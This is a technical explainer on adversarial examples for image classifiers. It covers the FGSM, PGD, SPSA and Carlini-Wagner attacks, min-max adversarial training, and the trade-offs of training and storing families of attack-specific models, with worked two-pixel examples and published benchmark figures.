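# Adversarial training against specific attacks and the families of models it produces

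## Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The change is often too faint for a person to notice. Adversarial training, one of the few defences that have remained effective, trains the model on these changed inputs with their correct labels. Many procedures can compute the change, and some researchers train a separate copy of the model against each procedure and keep the copies as a family.

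Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example" and constructed one for every image they tried. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a way to compute them quickly enough to use throughout training. Researchers had already demonstrated this kind of weakness in linear spam filters by 2004, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute.

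### A classifier, its loss and its gradient

An image classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights and written $\theta$. It takes an image $x$, a list of pixel values usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and returns a probability for each label. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the classifier does on an image $x$ whose correct label is $y$. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct label. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls, so a confident wrong answer produces a large loss.

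A gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as each number it depends on increases slightly. Ordinary training uses the gradient with respect to the weights and nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) explain in a set of MIT lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, that an attacker instead keeps the weights fixed, takes the gradient with respect to the pixels, written $\nabla_x L$, and nudges each pixel in the direction that raises the loss. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training networks, computes both gradients, so the attack needs no special tools.

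In the best-known adversarial example, Goodfellow and colleagues gave a photograph of a panda to GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into ImageNet categories. They then shifted every pixel value by 0.007, up or down according to the sign of the loss's slope with respect to that pixel. On GoogLeNet's scale, this shift corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiology, reprints the result, which was "panda" with 57.7% confidence before the change and "gibbon" with 99.3% after it. The loss rose from 0.55 to at least 4.96, since "panda" can have kept no more than 0.7% of the probability.

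Goodfellow and colleagues argue that adversarial examples work because many small changes add up. A linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and sums the products. If an attacker changes each of $n$ pixels by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. For a 28 × 28 image of a handwritten digit, $n = 784$. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, changing one pixel of average weight moves the sum by $0.25m$, while changing all 784 moves it by $196m$. Deep networks are not linear, but their designers build them from parts that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. The attack works very well on deep networks, which is decent evidence for this explanation but not proof. NIST mentions another possible explanation, that models rely on features that predict the label but do not match human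 perception.

Random noise reduces a network's accuracy much less than adversarial changes do, because the direction of a change matters far more than its size. On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues brought a small network's accuracy to zero with adversarial changes whose standard deviation was 0.063. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

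### Perturbation sets, budgets and norms

Write the changed image as $x + \delta$. The perturbation $\delta$ has one entry per pixel, and the perturbation set $S$ contains every $\delta$ that the attacker may use. Without some such limit the problem is meaningless, since an attacker could simply replace the panda with a real gibbon. Researchers usually define $S$ by a norm, which is a way of measuring the size of $\delta$, and a budget $\varepsilon$, the largest size allowed. Three norms matter here:

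- $\ell_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$.
- $\ell_2$ is ordinary straight-line distance, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.
- $\ell_1$ is the total of all the changes, $\|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|$.

An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, for instance, may change every pixel, but each by at most 8 of the 255 steps between black and white.

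A change that is small under one of these norms can be large under another. For example, one change to a 28 × 28 greyscale digit might shift all 784 pixels by 8/255, while another turns a single black pixel white. The first change is much smaller than the second under $\ell_\infty$ (0.03 versus 1), much larger under $\ell_1$ (24.6 versus 1), and about the same size under $\ell_2$ (0.88 versus 1). A budget that allows one of these changes can therefore exclude the other.

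Norms also don't cover every change that leaves a picture recognisable. A slight rotation can be a huge change by any of the three norms. The MIT notes also list small rotations, translations and displaced pixels as possible perturbation sets.

The perturbation set defines which changes to an input are allowed, and an attack algorithm searches that set for a harmful one. FGSM takes one step along the signs of the gradient, PGD takes many smaller steps, and SPSA estimates the gradient from the model's outputs alone. All three commonly search the same $\ell_\infty$ set, while an attack with an $\ell_2$ budget searches a different one. A defended model can therefore fail against a new attack either because the attack searches the same set more effectively or because it uses changes that the developer didn't allow for in training.

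### What the attacker knows

NIST uses the term evasion attack for an attack that feeds adversarial examples to a finished model, and sorts these attacks by the attacker's knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its weights and therefore its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see either the model's confidence scores or just the final label. Even so, NIST reports that recent black-box attacks typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. NIST (2026) has since released a draft successor for comment, but it focuses on attacks on agentic systems, so the 2025 edition remains more useful for image classifiers.

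In a transfer attack, an attacker without direct access to the target model computes adversarial examples on another model, often a substitute the attacker has trained, and uses them against the target. Szegedy and colleagues tried this with six small models trained on MNIST, making examples on each and testing them on the other five. The error rates ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. Adversarial examples can therefore transfer, but unreliably, and a model's success against transferred examples is weak evidence of how it would do against an attacker with direct access.

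An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with full knowledge of the defence. If the defence blurs images before classifying them, for example, the attacker looks for changes that survive blurring. Many defences have done well against standard attacks but failed against adaptive ones. NIST cites work by Tramèr and colleagues, who got past 13 published defences with adaptive attacks. If a defence chooses among several models, an adaptive attacker knows every model and the rule for choosing.

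### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small on unaltered images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker into the formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, the inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed change to the image can produce in the current model. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages this worst-case loss over all the images the model might meet, which come from the source $\mathcal{D}$. The outer minimization chooses the weights that make this average as low as possible.

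In practice the developer alternates between the two halves. For each small batch of images, an attack algorithm searches for the worst $\delta$ against the current weights. The developer then updates the weights on the changed images, as in ordinary training. Danskin's theorem justifies this update by showing that the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at the worst perturbation. Deep networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, as stated in the MIT notes, but the method still works on them.

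The formula doesn't specify a particular attack. If the worst-case loss is low across all of $S$, no attack that searches $S$ can fool the model, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Mądry and colleagues intended this, and contrast it with defending only against specific known attacks. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with FGSM or PGD, and the model never trains on the examples that the chosen attack fails to find.

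Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on an equal mixture of clean loss and loss on FGSM examples, which reduced its error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size was nearly useless, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. But FGSM examples computed on the original network gave the adversarially trained network an error rate of 19.6%. An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one who uses examples computed on another network. FGSM did slightly worse when applied directly to the trained network, which means that it missed some harmful perturbations.

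### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack with a stated budget. A robust accuracy figure cannot be interpreted without knowing which attack was used. It is an upper limit on the model's worst-case accuracy within that budget, because a stronger attack could lower it.

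RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs the same set of attacks, AutoAttack, on every entry, which makes the comparison fairly uniform. Its best-known table covers CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. In that table, an undefended network has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%. The network from Mądry and colleagues' paper has 87.14% and 44.04%. The leading entry, a much larger network trained with an additional 300 million synthetic images, has 93.68% and 73.71%.

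Even a standard set of attacks can make a model look more robust than it is. One entry on the same table had a robust accuracy of 71.28% under AutoAttack, but this fell to 64.20% when the evaluation also included adversarial examples transferred from the network its developers had based it on.

Clean accuracy usually falls as robust accuracy rises, probably because a robust classifier needs a more complicated decision boundary. It has to put each training image and the whole perturbation set around it on the correct side of the boundary, which must therefore bend much more than an ordinary classifier's. A network too small to represent such a boundary loses accuracy on clean images or fails to learn anything useful. Mądry and colleagues found that robust networks need significantly more capacity than ordinary ones.

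NIST calls the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy inherent, but its size varies a lot. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered the error rate on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. On CIFAR-10, the loss of clean accuracy has shrunk over the years but has not disappeared. Among the RobustBench entries with the same architecture as the undefended network, the most robust has a robust accuracy of 67.73% and a clean accuracy of 92.16%, which is 2.6 percentage points below the undefended network's. Reaching those figures also took 20 million synthetic images.

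### A family of attack-specific models

The goal of the min-max formula is one model that withstands everything in $S$. Luo, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Robust Conformal Prediction Against Adversarial Attacks in Medical Imaging*, start instead from a list of known attacks $g_1, \dots, g_m$, such as FGSM, PGD and SPSA. In their notation, $f_0$ is the undefended model, trained on clean data only, and each attack-specific model $f_j$ is adversarially trained against attack $g_j$ only. The family is the collection $f_0, f_1, \dots, f_m$, which the developer trains in advance and saves.

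Luo and colleagues define $g_j$ as a function of an image, its label and the undefended model $f_0$, so each attack computes its perturbation against $f_0$. Applying that perturbation to $f_j$ is therefore a transfer attack. An attacker with access to $f_j$ would run the same algorithm against $f_j$ itself, which is generally a harder test.

Whether a family is worth training and storing depends on how well each $f_j$ withstands the attacks it was not trained on, and on whether a system that keeps several models can do better than the best single one. If the model trained against the strongest attack also withstands all the others, the rest of the family adds little. A system with several models would have to pick the right one, or combine their answers sensibly, without being told which attack is being used or whether there is an attack at all.

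## How the FGSM, PGD and SPSA attacks work

FGSM, PGD and SPSA are three procedures for getting close to the inner maximum of the min-max formula. An image of just two pixels is enough to show how they differ. Suppose that an attacker may change each pixel by at most 1, and that changing them by $d_1$ and $d_2$ raises the loss by

$$L = d_1 + 0.2\,d_2 - 2\,d_1 d_2$$

Increasing either pixel alone raises the loss. But the last term makes the pixels interact, so increasing both together can lower it.

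The perturbation set here is a square, and the maximum must lie at a corner because $L$ changes linearly when only one pixel moves. $L$ is −0.8 at (1, 1), 2.8 at (1, −1), 1.2 at (−1, 1) and −3.2 at (−1, −1), so the best attack is (1, −1). Real images have too many corners to check. Even for a 28 × 28 digit, the perturbation set has $2^{784}$ corners, and the worst perturbation for a deep network may not lie at one of them.

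### FGSM: one signed step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, changes the image once:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

As before, the loss $L$ depends on the weights $\theta$, the image $x$ and its correct label $y$. The sign function replaces each gradient entry with +1 or −1, according to its sign. Multiplying by the budget $\varepsilon$ then moves every pixel up or down by the full amount allowed. If a pixel ends up outside the valid range of 0 to 1, the attacker clips it back.

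The step uses the sign of the gradient because the $\ell_\infty$ limit applies to each pixel separately. Against a linear loss, the attacker does best by changing every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Under $\ell_2$ the limit applies to all the pixels together, and the best step is $\varepsilon\, g / \|g\|_2$, where $g$ is the gradient. This step changes pixels with steeper slopes more. The general rule, given in the MIT notes by Mądry and colleagues, is to choose the change in the perturbation set that correlates most strongly with the gradient.

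This reasoning is exact for logistic regression, which adds up weighted pixels and turns the sum into a probability, so FGSM finds the worst change in the set for such a model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.25. In a deep network, the gradient describes the loss only close to the original image, but FGSM relies on it all the way to the edge of the set.

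FGSM fails in the two-pixel example. The gradient at any point is $(1 - 2d_2,\; 0.2 - 2d_1)$, which is (1, 0.2) at the original image. Both signs are positive, so FGSM moves to (1, 1). A linear loss would have risen by 1.2, but the actual loss falls by 0.8, so the attack helps the model. The slope for the second pixel turns negative once $d_1$ passes 0.1, and FGSM misses this change because it computes the gradient only once, at the original image.

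The problem does not appear at budgets below 0.1, where FGSM picks the best corner of the smaller square. Mądry and colleagues describe the same effect in real networks, where the loss at small budgets is often close enough to linear that FGSM's examples lie near PGD's.

At a larger budget, single-step and multi-step attacks can perturb an input in very different directions. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) compared one of each on Inception v3, an undefended ImageNet network. The single-step attack was a variant of FGSM that steps towards the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The average cosine similarity between the two attacks' perturbations was 0.13, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are perpendicular.

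FGSM is fast because it needs only one gradient per image. Carlini and Wagner (2016) stress in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that FGSM's inventors designed it to be fast rather than optimal. The MIT notes advise strongly against using it for either attack or defence.

### PGD: many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller signed steps and computes a new gradient before each one:

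$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The image after $t$ steps is $x^t$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. If a step takes the image outside the perturbation set, the projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves it to the nearest point inside. For an $\ell_\infty$ set, this means clipping each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. The method is called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.

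Each step of PGD has to use the gradient at the current image $x^t$. Reusing the gradient at the original image $x$ would only reach the same point as FGSM in smaller steps. The formula in Mądry and colleagues' 2017 paper has $x$ instead of $x^t$, presumably by mistake, since the MIT notes have $x^t$.

With steps of 0.25 from (0, 0), PGD solves the two-pixel problem in six steps:

| Step | Gradient before the step | Signs | New $(d_1, d_2)$ | $L$ |
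|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.2) | (+, +) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.175 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.3) | (+, −) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| 3 | (1, −0.8) | (+, −) | (0.75, −0.25) | 1.075 |
| 4 | (1.5, −1.3) | (+, −) | (1, −0.5) | 1.9 |
| 5 | (2, −1.8) | (+, −) | (1, −0.75) | 2.35 |
| 6 | (2.5, −1.8) | (+, −) | (1, −1) | 2.8 |

PGD's first step goes in the same direction as FGSM's. By the second step, the slope for the second pixel has changed sign, so PGD reverses that pixel's direction. From the fifth step on, projection keeps the first pixel at 1; the fifth step would otherwise have taken it to 1.25. Once the image reaches (1, −1), it stays there because further steps would move both pixels out of the square.

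Mądry and colleagues start PGD from a random point in the perturbation set instead of from the original image. The starting point can affect where PGD ends. For example, from (−0.5, 0.75), PGD moves to (−0.75, 1) and then to (−1, 1), where $L$ is 1.2. It stays there because every small allowed move lowers the loss, even though the loss rises more than twice as much at another corner. The usual remedy is to run PGD from several random points and keep the result with the highest loss.

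This might not work on a real network, whose loss could have a vast number of such traps. Mądry and colleagues checked by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The runs ended far apart, at changes roughly at right angles to one another, but their final loss values were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients will do much better than PGD, though they acknowledge that isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist. The peaks in the two-pixel example, at 1.2 and 2.8, differ more than those PGD found in the networks they tested.

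PGD is thus a family of attacks with several settings. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a network against seven-step PGD with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale and a step size of 2. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3 and a step size of 0.01, accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under one 40-step PGD run and 89.3% under 20 runs of 100 steps each. Forty steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by only 0.4, while the allowed range is 0.6 wide, so the shorter runs could not cross the whole range. On each dataset, the network and the perturbation set stayed the same, and accuracy fell only because the search improved.

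### SPSA: a gradient from pairs of loss values

FGSM and PGD need the gradient, which a black-box attacker does not have. The attacker could estimate it by nudging one pixel value up and then down, comparing the two losses, and repeating this for every other value. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so estimating one gradient this way would take 6,144 evaluations of the model.

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) nudges all the pixels at once. It began as a general optimization method for systems whose inner workings are unknown or hard to model. Spall (1998), in *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization*, describes using it to time the traffic signals of a whole road network. Each estimate takes two measurements, however many quantities there are to adjust. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial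 Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, turned the method into an attack on image classifiers. Writing $L(x)$ for the loss on image $x$ with its correct label, the attack repeats two operations:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{L(x^t + h v_i) - L(x^t - h v_i)}{2h}\; v_i$$

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\, \hat g\big)$$

Each $v_i$ is a random direction with one entry per pixel, either +1 or −1 with equal chance. $h$ sets how far the attacker probes in each direction, and $n$ is how many directions the attacker tries before taking a step. The estimated gradient is $\hat g$, and $\alpha$ and $\Pi_{x+S}$ mean the same as in PGD. Luo and colleagues use $\mathrm{sign}(\hat g)$ in the second line, so each step has the same form as a PGD step.

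Uesato and colleagues write the update with a minus sign because they minimize a margin instead of maximizing a loss. The margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. It is negative when the model misclassifies the image.

Two function values give a noisy estimate of the gradient at thousands of pixels. For a small $h$, the fraction in the formula is close to the sum of all the gradient entries, each multiplied by its sign in $v_i$. Multiplying this sum by one pixel's sign restores that pixel's gradient entry, since $(+1)^2 = (-1)^2 = 1$. The other entries keep random signs, so they tend to cancel as the estimate is averaged over more directions.

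The two-pixel example shows the cancellation completely. Take $h = 0.1$ and start at (0, 0).

- In direction (1, 1), $L$ is 0.10 at (0.1, 0.1) and −0.14 at (−0.1, −0.1). The difference of 0.24, divided by 0.2, is 1.2, so this direction gives an estimate of (1.2, 1.2).
- In direction (1, −1), $L$ is 0.10 at (0.1, −0.1) and −0.06 at (−0.1, 0.1). The difference of 0.16, divided by 0.2, is 0.8, so this direction gives (0.8, −0.8).

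The two estimates average to (1, 0.2), the exact gradient, although neither was right alone and the second had the wrong sign for the second pixel. The other two directions, (−1, −1) and (−1, 1), would repeat these results. Because the most complicated term in $L$ is a product of two pixels, averaging over both directions gives the exact gradient at every other point too. With Luo and colleagues' signed steps of 0.25, SPSA would therefore follow PGD's path to (1, −1), using 24 loss evaluations instead of six gradients.

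Real images need many more directions. If all 3,072 gradient entries of a CIFAR-10 image had the same size, an estimate from one random direction would get the sign right for about 51% of them, barely better than guessing. Averaging over 8,192 directions would get about 95% right.

*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) describes an SPSA test of that size against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, with a batch of 8,192 and 40 steps. If the batch counts directions, as in Uesato and colleagues' algorithm, one image could take about 655,000 evaluations, and each step would take more evaluations than probing every pixel value separately. The saving Spall describes depends on errors averaging out over many steps that each take few evaluations, and 40 steps allow little averaging.

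SPSA took more computation than PGD but was a slightly weaker attack. The model's accuracy was 64.9% under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD. Uesato and colleagues had found a similar gap with their own PGD-trained network, which had an accuracy of 51% under SPSA and 47% under a gradient attack. SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of the images. They described gradient-free attacks like SPSA as orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient-based ones.

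SPSA is useful when the gradient is missing or misleading. Uesato and colleagues tested a defence that compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it, a step that has no gradient. Adversarial examples computed on the undefended network reduced the combined system's accuracy on ImageNet to 15%, at a budget of 2 on the 0–255 scale. SPSA, which needed only the whole system's outputs, reduced it to 0%. SPSA also compares points some distance apart, whereas a gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood. That can help against gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are misleading but small changes to the input can still fool it.

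SPSA needs the model's confidence scores, or some other output from which the attacker can compute a loss. If the model returns only a label, both probes in most pairs will get the same label, and the estimated gradient will be zero.

### Carlini-Wagner: the smallest change that works

FGSM, PGD and SPSA take the budget as given and try to do as much damage as possible within it. Carlini and Wagner's attack instead looks for the smallest change that makes the model choose a wrong label $t$. Its $\ell_2$ version solves

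$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where $Z(x')_i$ is the model's raw score for label $i$, before it converts the scores into probabilities. The function $f$ is positive while some other label still beats $t$. The number $\kappa$ sets how clearly $t$ must win, and $c$ sets how much winning matters compared with keeping the change small. To keep pixels in the valid range, Carlini and Wagner write the changed image as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimize over $w$. They search for a good $c$ in 20 rounds, each with 10,000 optimization steps. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) accordingly describes the attack as generally stronger than FGSM but more expensive.

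In the two-pixel example, suppose the model makes a mistake once the loss has risen by 1. PGD would still go to the corner (1, −1), while an attack that minimizes $\ell_2$ distance would stop near (0.6, −0.4), about half as far from the original. Despite its name, the attack that Mądry and colleagues list as "CW" is PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss function, so it works within a fixed budget instead of minimizing distance.

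### One perturbation set and three ways to search it

FGSM, PGD and SPSA usually search the same $\ell_\infty$ set, so PGD could in principle return any change to the input that FGSM or SPSA returns. The three differ in how well they search, what access to the model they need and how much computation they use.

Uesato and colleagues measure the first of these differences by a model's obscurity to an attack, which they define as the true worst-case loss minus the loss that the attack reaches. In the two-pixel example, obscurity is 2.8 − (−0.8) = 3.6 for FGSM, 1.6 for the PGD run that got stuck at (−1, 1), and zero for PGD started at (0, 0). Nobody can compute obscurity exactly for a real network, but a stronger attack can still prove that it is large, as SPSA did for the JPEG defence.

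A family with one model each for FGSM, PGD and SPSA therefore contains three attempts at one min-max problem, if all three attacks use the same norm and budget. An attack's name does not specify these. PGD, for example, can search an $\ell_2$ set if the attacker changes the step and the projection. This is why RobustBench specifies the norm and budget, such as $\ell_\infty$ and 8/255, separately from its attack, AutoAttack. Mendonça, Maroto and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training with informed data selection*, list AutoAttack's four components as two versions of PGD, the targeted attack Fast Adaptive Boundary, and the black-box Square Attack.

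### What "attack-specific" can mean

An adversarially trained model learns from examples that someone made in a particular way, and it can be specific to any part of that recipe:

1. The attack algorithm, including its settings. Seven-step PGD and 20-step PGD are different searches.
2. The perturbation set, meaning the kind of change, such as independent pixel changes or rotations.
3. The budget, which fixes how large a change of that kind may be.
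4. The source model, on which the attacker or developer computed the examples.

A label such as "PGD model" names the attack algorithm but not the budget, the source model or the norm. In Luo and colleagues' formulas, FGSM, PGD and SPSA share one budget and one source model, the undefended $f_0$, and their sign steps are consistent with an $\ell_\infty$ set. Their attack-specific models therefore differ only in the attack algorithm used.

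The model used to compute the adversarial examples can matter more than the attack algorithm. Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network using seven-step PGD with a budget of 8. The network's accuracy was 50.0% when they computed the examples on the network itself, 64.2% when they used a separately trained copy, and 86.0% when they used a copy trained only on clean images. The last figure is close to the network's 87.3% accuracy on clean images.

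Adversarial examples computed on a model itself usually fool it more often than examples computed on another model, but this order can reverse after single-step adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a version of Inception v3 trained this way, using their least-likely-label variant of FGSM. Its error rate was 26.6% on examples computed on the model itself and 36.3% on examples computed on Inception v4, an undefended network. They attribute the reversal to gradient masking. The undefended Inception v3 showed the usual pattern, with error rates of 69.6% on its own examples and 43.8% on those from Inception v4.

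When FGSM and PGD use the same source model and the same $\ell_\infty$ budget, such as 8/255, they differ only in how they search for perturbations. If a model trained on FGSM examples withstands FGSM but fails against PGD, the perturbations that fool it were in the allowed set throughout training, but FGSM did not find them. The developer can respond by using a better search, without changing the allowed set.

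PGD at 4/255 and PGD at 8/255 use the same algorithm and make the same kind of change, but with different budgets. The larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does, so a model that correctly classifies every version of an image within 8/255 also does so within 4/255. The reverse does not follow, since training at 4/255 never covers the larger changes.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness (Python Library)*, publish ImageNet models that show how this works out:

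| Test budget | Undefended model | Trained at 4/255 | Trained at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean images) | 76.13% | 62.42% | 47.91% |
| 4/255 | 0.04% | 33.58% | 33.06% |
| 8/255 | 0.01% | 13.13% | 19.63% |
| 16/255 | 0.01% | 1.53% | 5.00% |

The model trained at 8/255 does better at 8/255 and nearly matches the other model at 4/255, but its clean accuracy is 14.5 percentage points lower. Because the larger budget includes every perturbation the smaller one allows, a single model's true robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. But training at the larger budget isn't guaranteed to produce the better model at the smaller one. Keeping both models can therefore make sense, though more for accuracy on clean images than for robustness to the attacks.

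Replacing $\ell_\infty$ PGD with a rotation changes the perturbation set, and neither set contains the other. Turning a picture slightly can switch a pixel on a sharp edge from black to white, a much larger change than an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 allows. The faint pattern that PGD adds to an image, meanwhile, is not a rotation by any angle. Robustness to one therefore does not logically imply robustness to the other. The attacker may not need a clever algorithm, since trying many angles within a small range is quick. Adding steps or restarts to PGD would not help the defender, because projection always returns the image to the $\ell_\infty$ set. To cover rotations directly, the developer has to include them in the perturbation set used for training.

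## How attack-specific models are trained and stored

The two main ways to train an attack-specific model differ in the source model for the adversarial examples. In static adversarial training, the developer computes the examples once from a finished model, usually the undefended $f_0$. In on-the-fly adversarial training, the source is the model being trained, so the developer has to compute new examples at every step.

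### The two procedures

Static training of a model $f_j$ against an attack $g_j$ goes as follows:

1. Train $f_0$ on clean images and freeze its weights.
2. For every training image $x$ with label $y$, compute $x' = g_j(x, y, f_0)$.
3. Store each $x'$ with its correct label $y$.
4. Train $f_j$ on the stored pairs as if they were ordinary data, then save its weights.

On-the-fly training moves the attack inside the training loop:

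1. Give $f_j$ its starting weights.
2. Take a small batch of clean images and compute $x' = g_j(x, y, f_j)$ for each, using the current weights of $f_j$.
3. Update the weights on these images and discard the images.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until training ends, then save the weights.

Either procedure can mix clean images into the training data. Luo and colleagues give a static algorithm that uses only attacked images, although their description of the experiments could also fit on-the-fly training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on the fly with FGSM, which let them "continually update our supply of adversarial examples" as the model changed.

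Even examples generated on the fly are slightly out of date once the model has trained on them, because training changes the weights. Gradient descent also cannot account for how FGSM's perturbations will change in response, because the sign function's derivative is zero almost everywhere. But the next batch of examples is generated using the new weights, whereas a static set stays the same throughout training.

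### Why static training can leave a model exposed

As an example of what can go wrong, suppose a linear classifier takes images with two pixels, $p_1$ and $p_2$, measured from mid-grey so that dark values are negative. Class A images are at (1, 0.2) and class B images are at (−1, −0.2). The classifier outputs A when its score is positive, and an attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.6.

Let $f_0$ have the score $p_1 + 2p_2$. To attack a class A image, FGSM lowers both pixels by 0.6, which changes the image to (0.4, −0.4) and reduces its score from 1.4 to −0.4. The stored class B image is the negative of this one, (−0.4, 0.4). A dark second pixel therefore indicates class A in the stored images, but class B in clean images. Training from zero weights on the two stored images produces a model with a score proportional to $p_1 - p_2$, whose weight on the second pixel has the wrong sign for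 clean images.

| Model | Score | Clean image of class A | Attack computed on $f_0$ | Attack computed on the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended $f_0$ | $p_1 + 2p_2$ | 1.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Static | $p_1 - p_2$ | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| On-the-fly | $p_1$ | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The static model classifies clean images and stored attacks correctly, so its weakness would not show up in an ordinary test. An attacker who computes the model's gradient can still fool it by raising the second pixel instead of lowering it. On-the-fly training prevents this because the attack lowers the second pixel whenever the model gives it a positive weight and raises it whenever the weight is negative. The pixel is misleading in both cases, so training pushes its weight towards zero. The model then relies on the first pixel, which the attacker cannot push past mid-grey.

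### Attacking the retrained model again

In *MULDEF*, Srisakaokul, Yang and colleagues (2018) observed this failure in real networks. They trained a network on clean images and computed adversarial examples on it. They then trained a new network, $M_1$, with the same architecture on the clean images plus some of those examples. They trained three more networks, $M_2$ to $M_4$, each on examples from all the networks before it. The budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 0.05 for CIFAR-10.

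| Attack and dataset | Original network, examples made on it | Average of $M_1$ to $M_4$, same examples | $M_1$, fresh examples made on $M_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, MNIST | 11.46% | 95.40% | 1.94% |
| FGSM, CIFAR-10 | 14.47% | 61.08% | 14.62% |
| PGD, MNIST | 0.01% | 97.03% | 0.00% |
| PGD, CIFAR-10 | 15.20% | 65.81% | 15.06% |

Retraining made the networks withstand the old examples, but $M_1$ was no safer than the original network against attacks aimed at it. Under FGSM on MNIST, it was even less accurate than the original. Clean accuracy hardly changed. On MNIST, it was 99.03% for the original and 98.65% for the FGSM version of $M_1$.

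Adding more adversarial examples to the training set didn't help on MNIST. Srisakaokul and colleagues enlarged the MNIST set by only 15% and the CIFAR-10 set by 25%, but they also tried larger amounts of FGSM examples. On MNIST, accuracy on fresh examples fell from 8.87% with no adversarial training to under 2.50% once the added examples exceeded half the size of the original set. More rounds of retraining didn't help much either. $M_4$ had learned from the examples of four earlier networks, yet its accuracy on its own FGSM examples was 4.73% on MNIST and 20.85% on CIFAR-10. They therefore kept all the networks and had the system choose among them at random.

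A direct comparison of the two procedures comes from Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*. They used census records instead of images, and the task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The attacker could change six numerical columns, such as age and hours worked. The static models learned from the clean records plus ten PGD copies made on a frozen undefended model. The figures below are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, under PGD computed on each model itself with a budget of 0.3:

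| Model | Undefended | Static | On-the-fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 64.12% | 29.58% | 71.88% |
| Small neural network | 62.75% | 4.45% | 74.20% |

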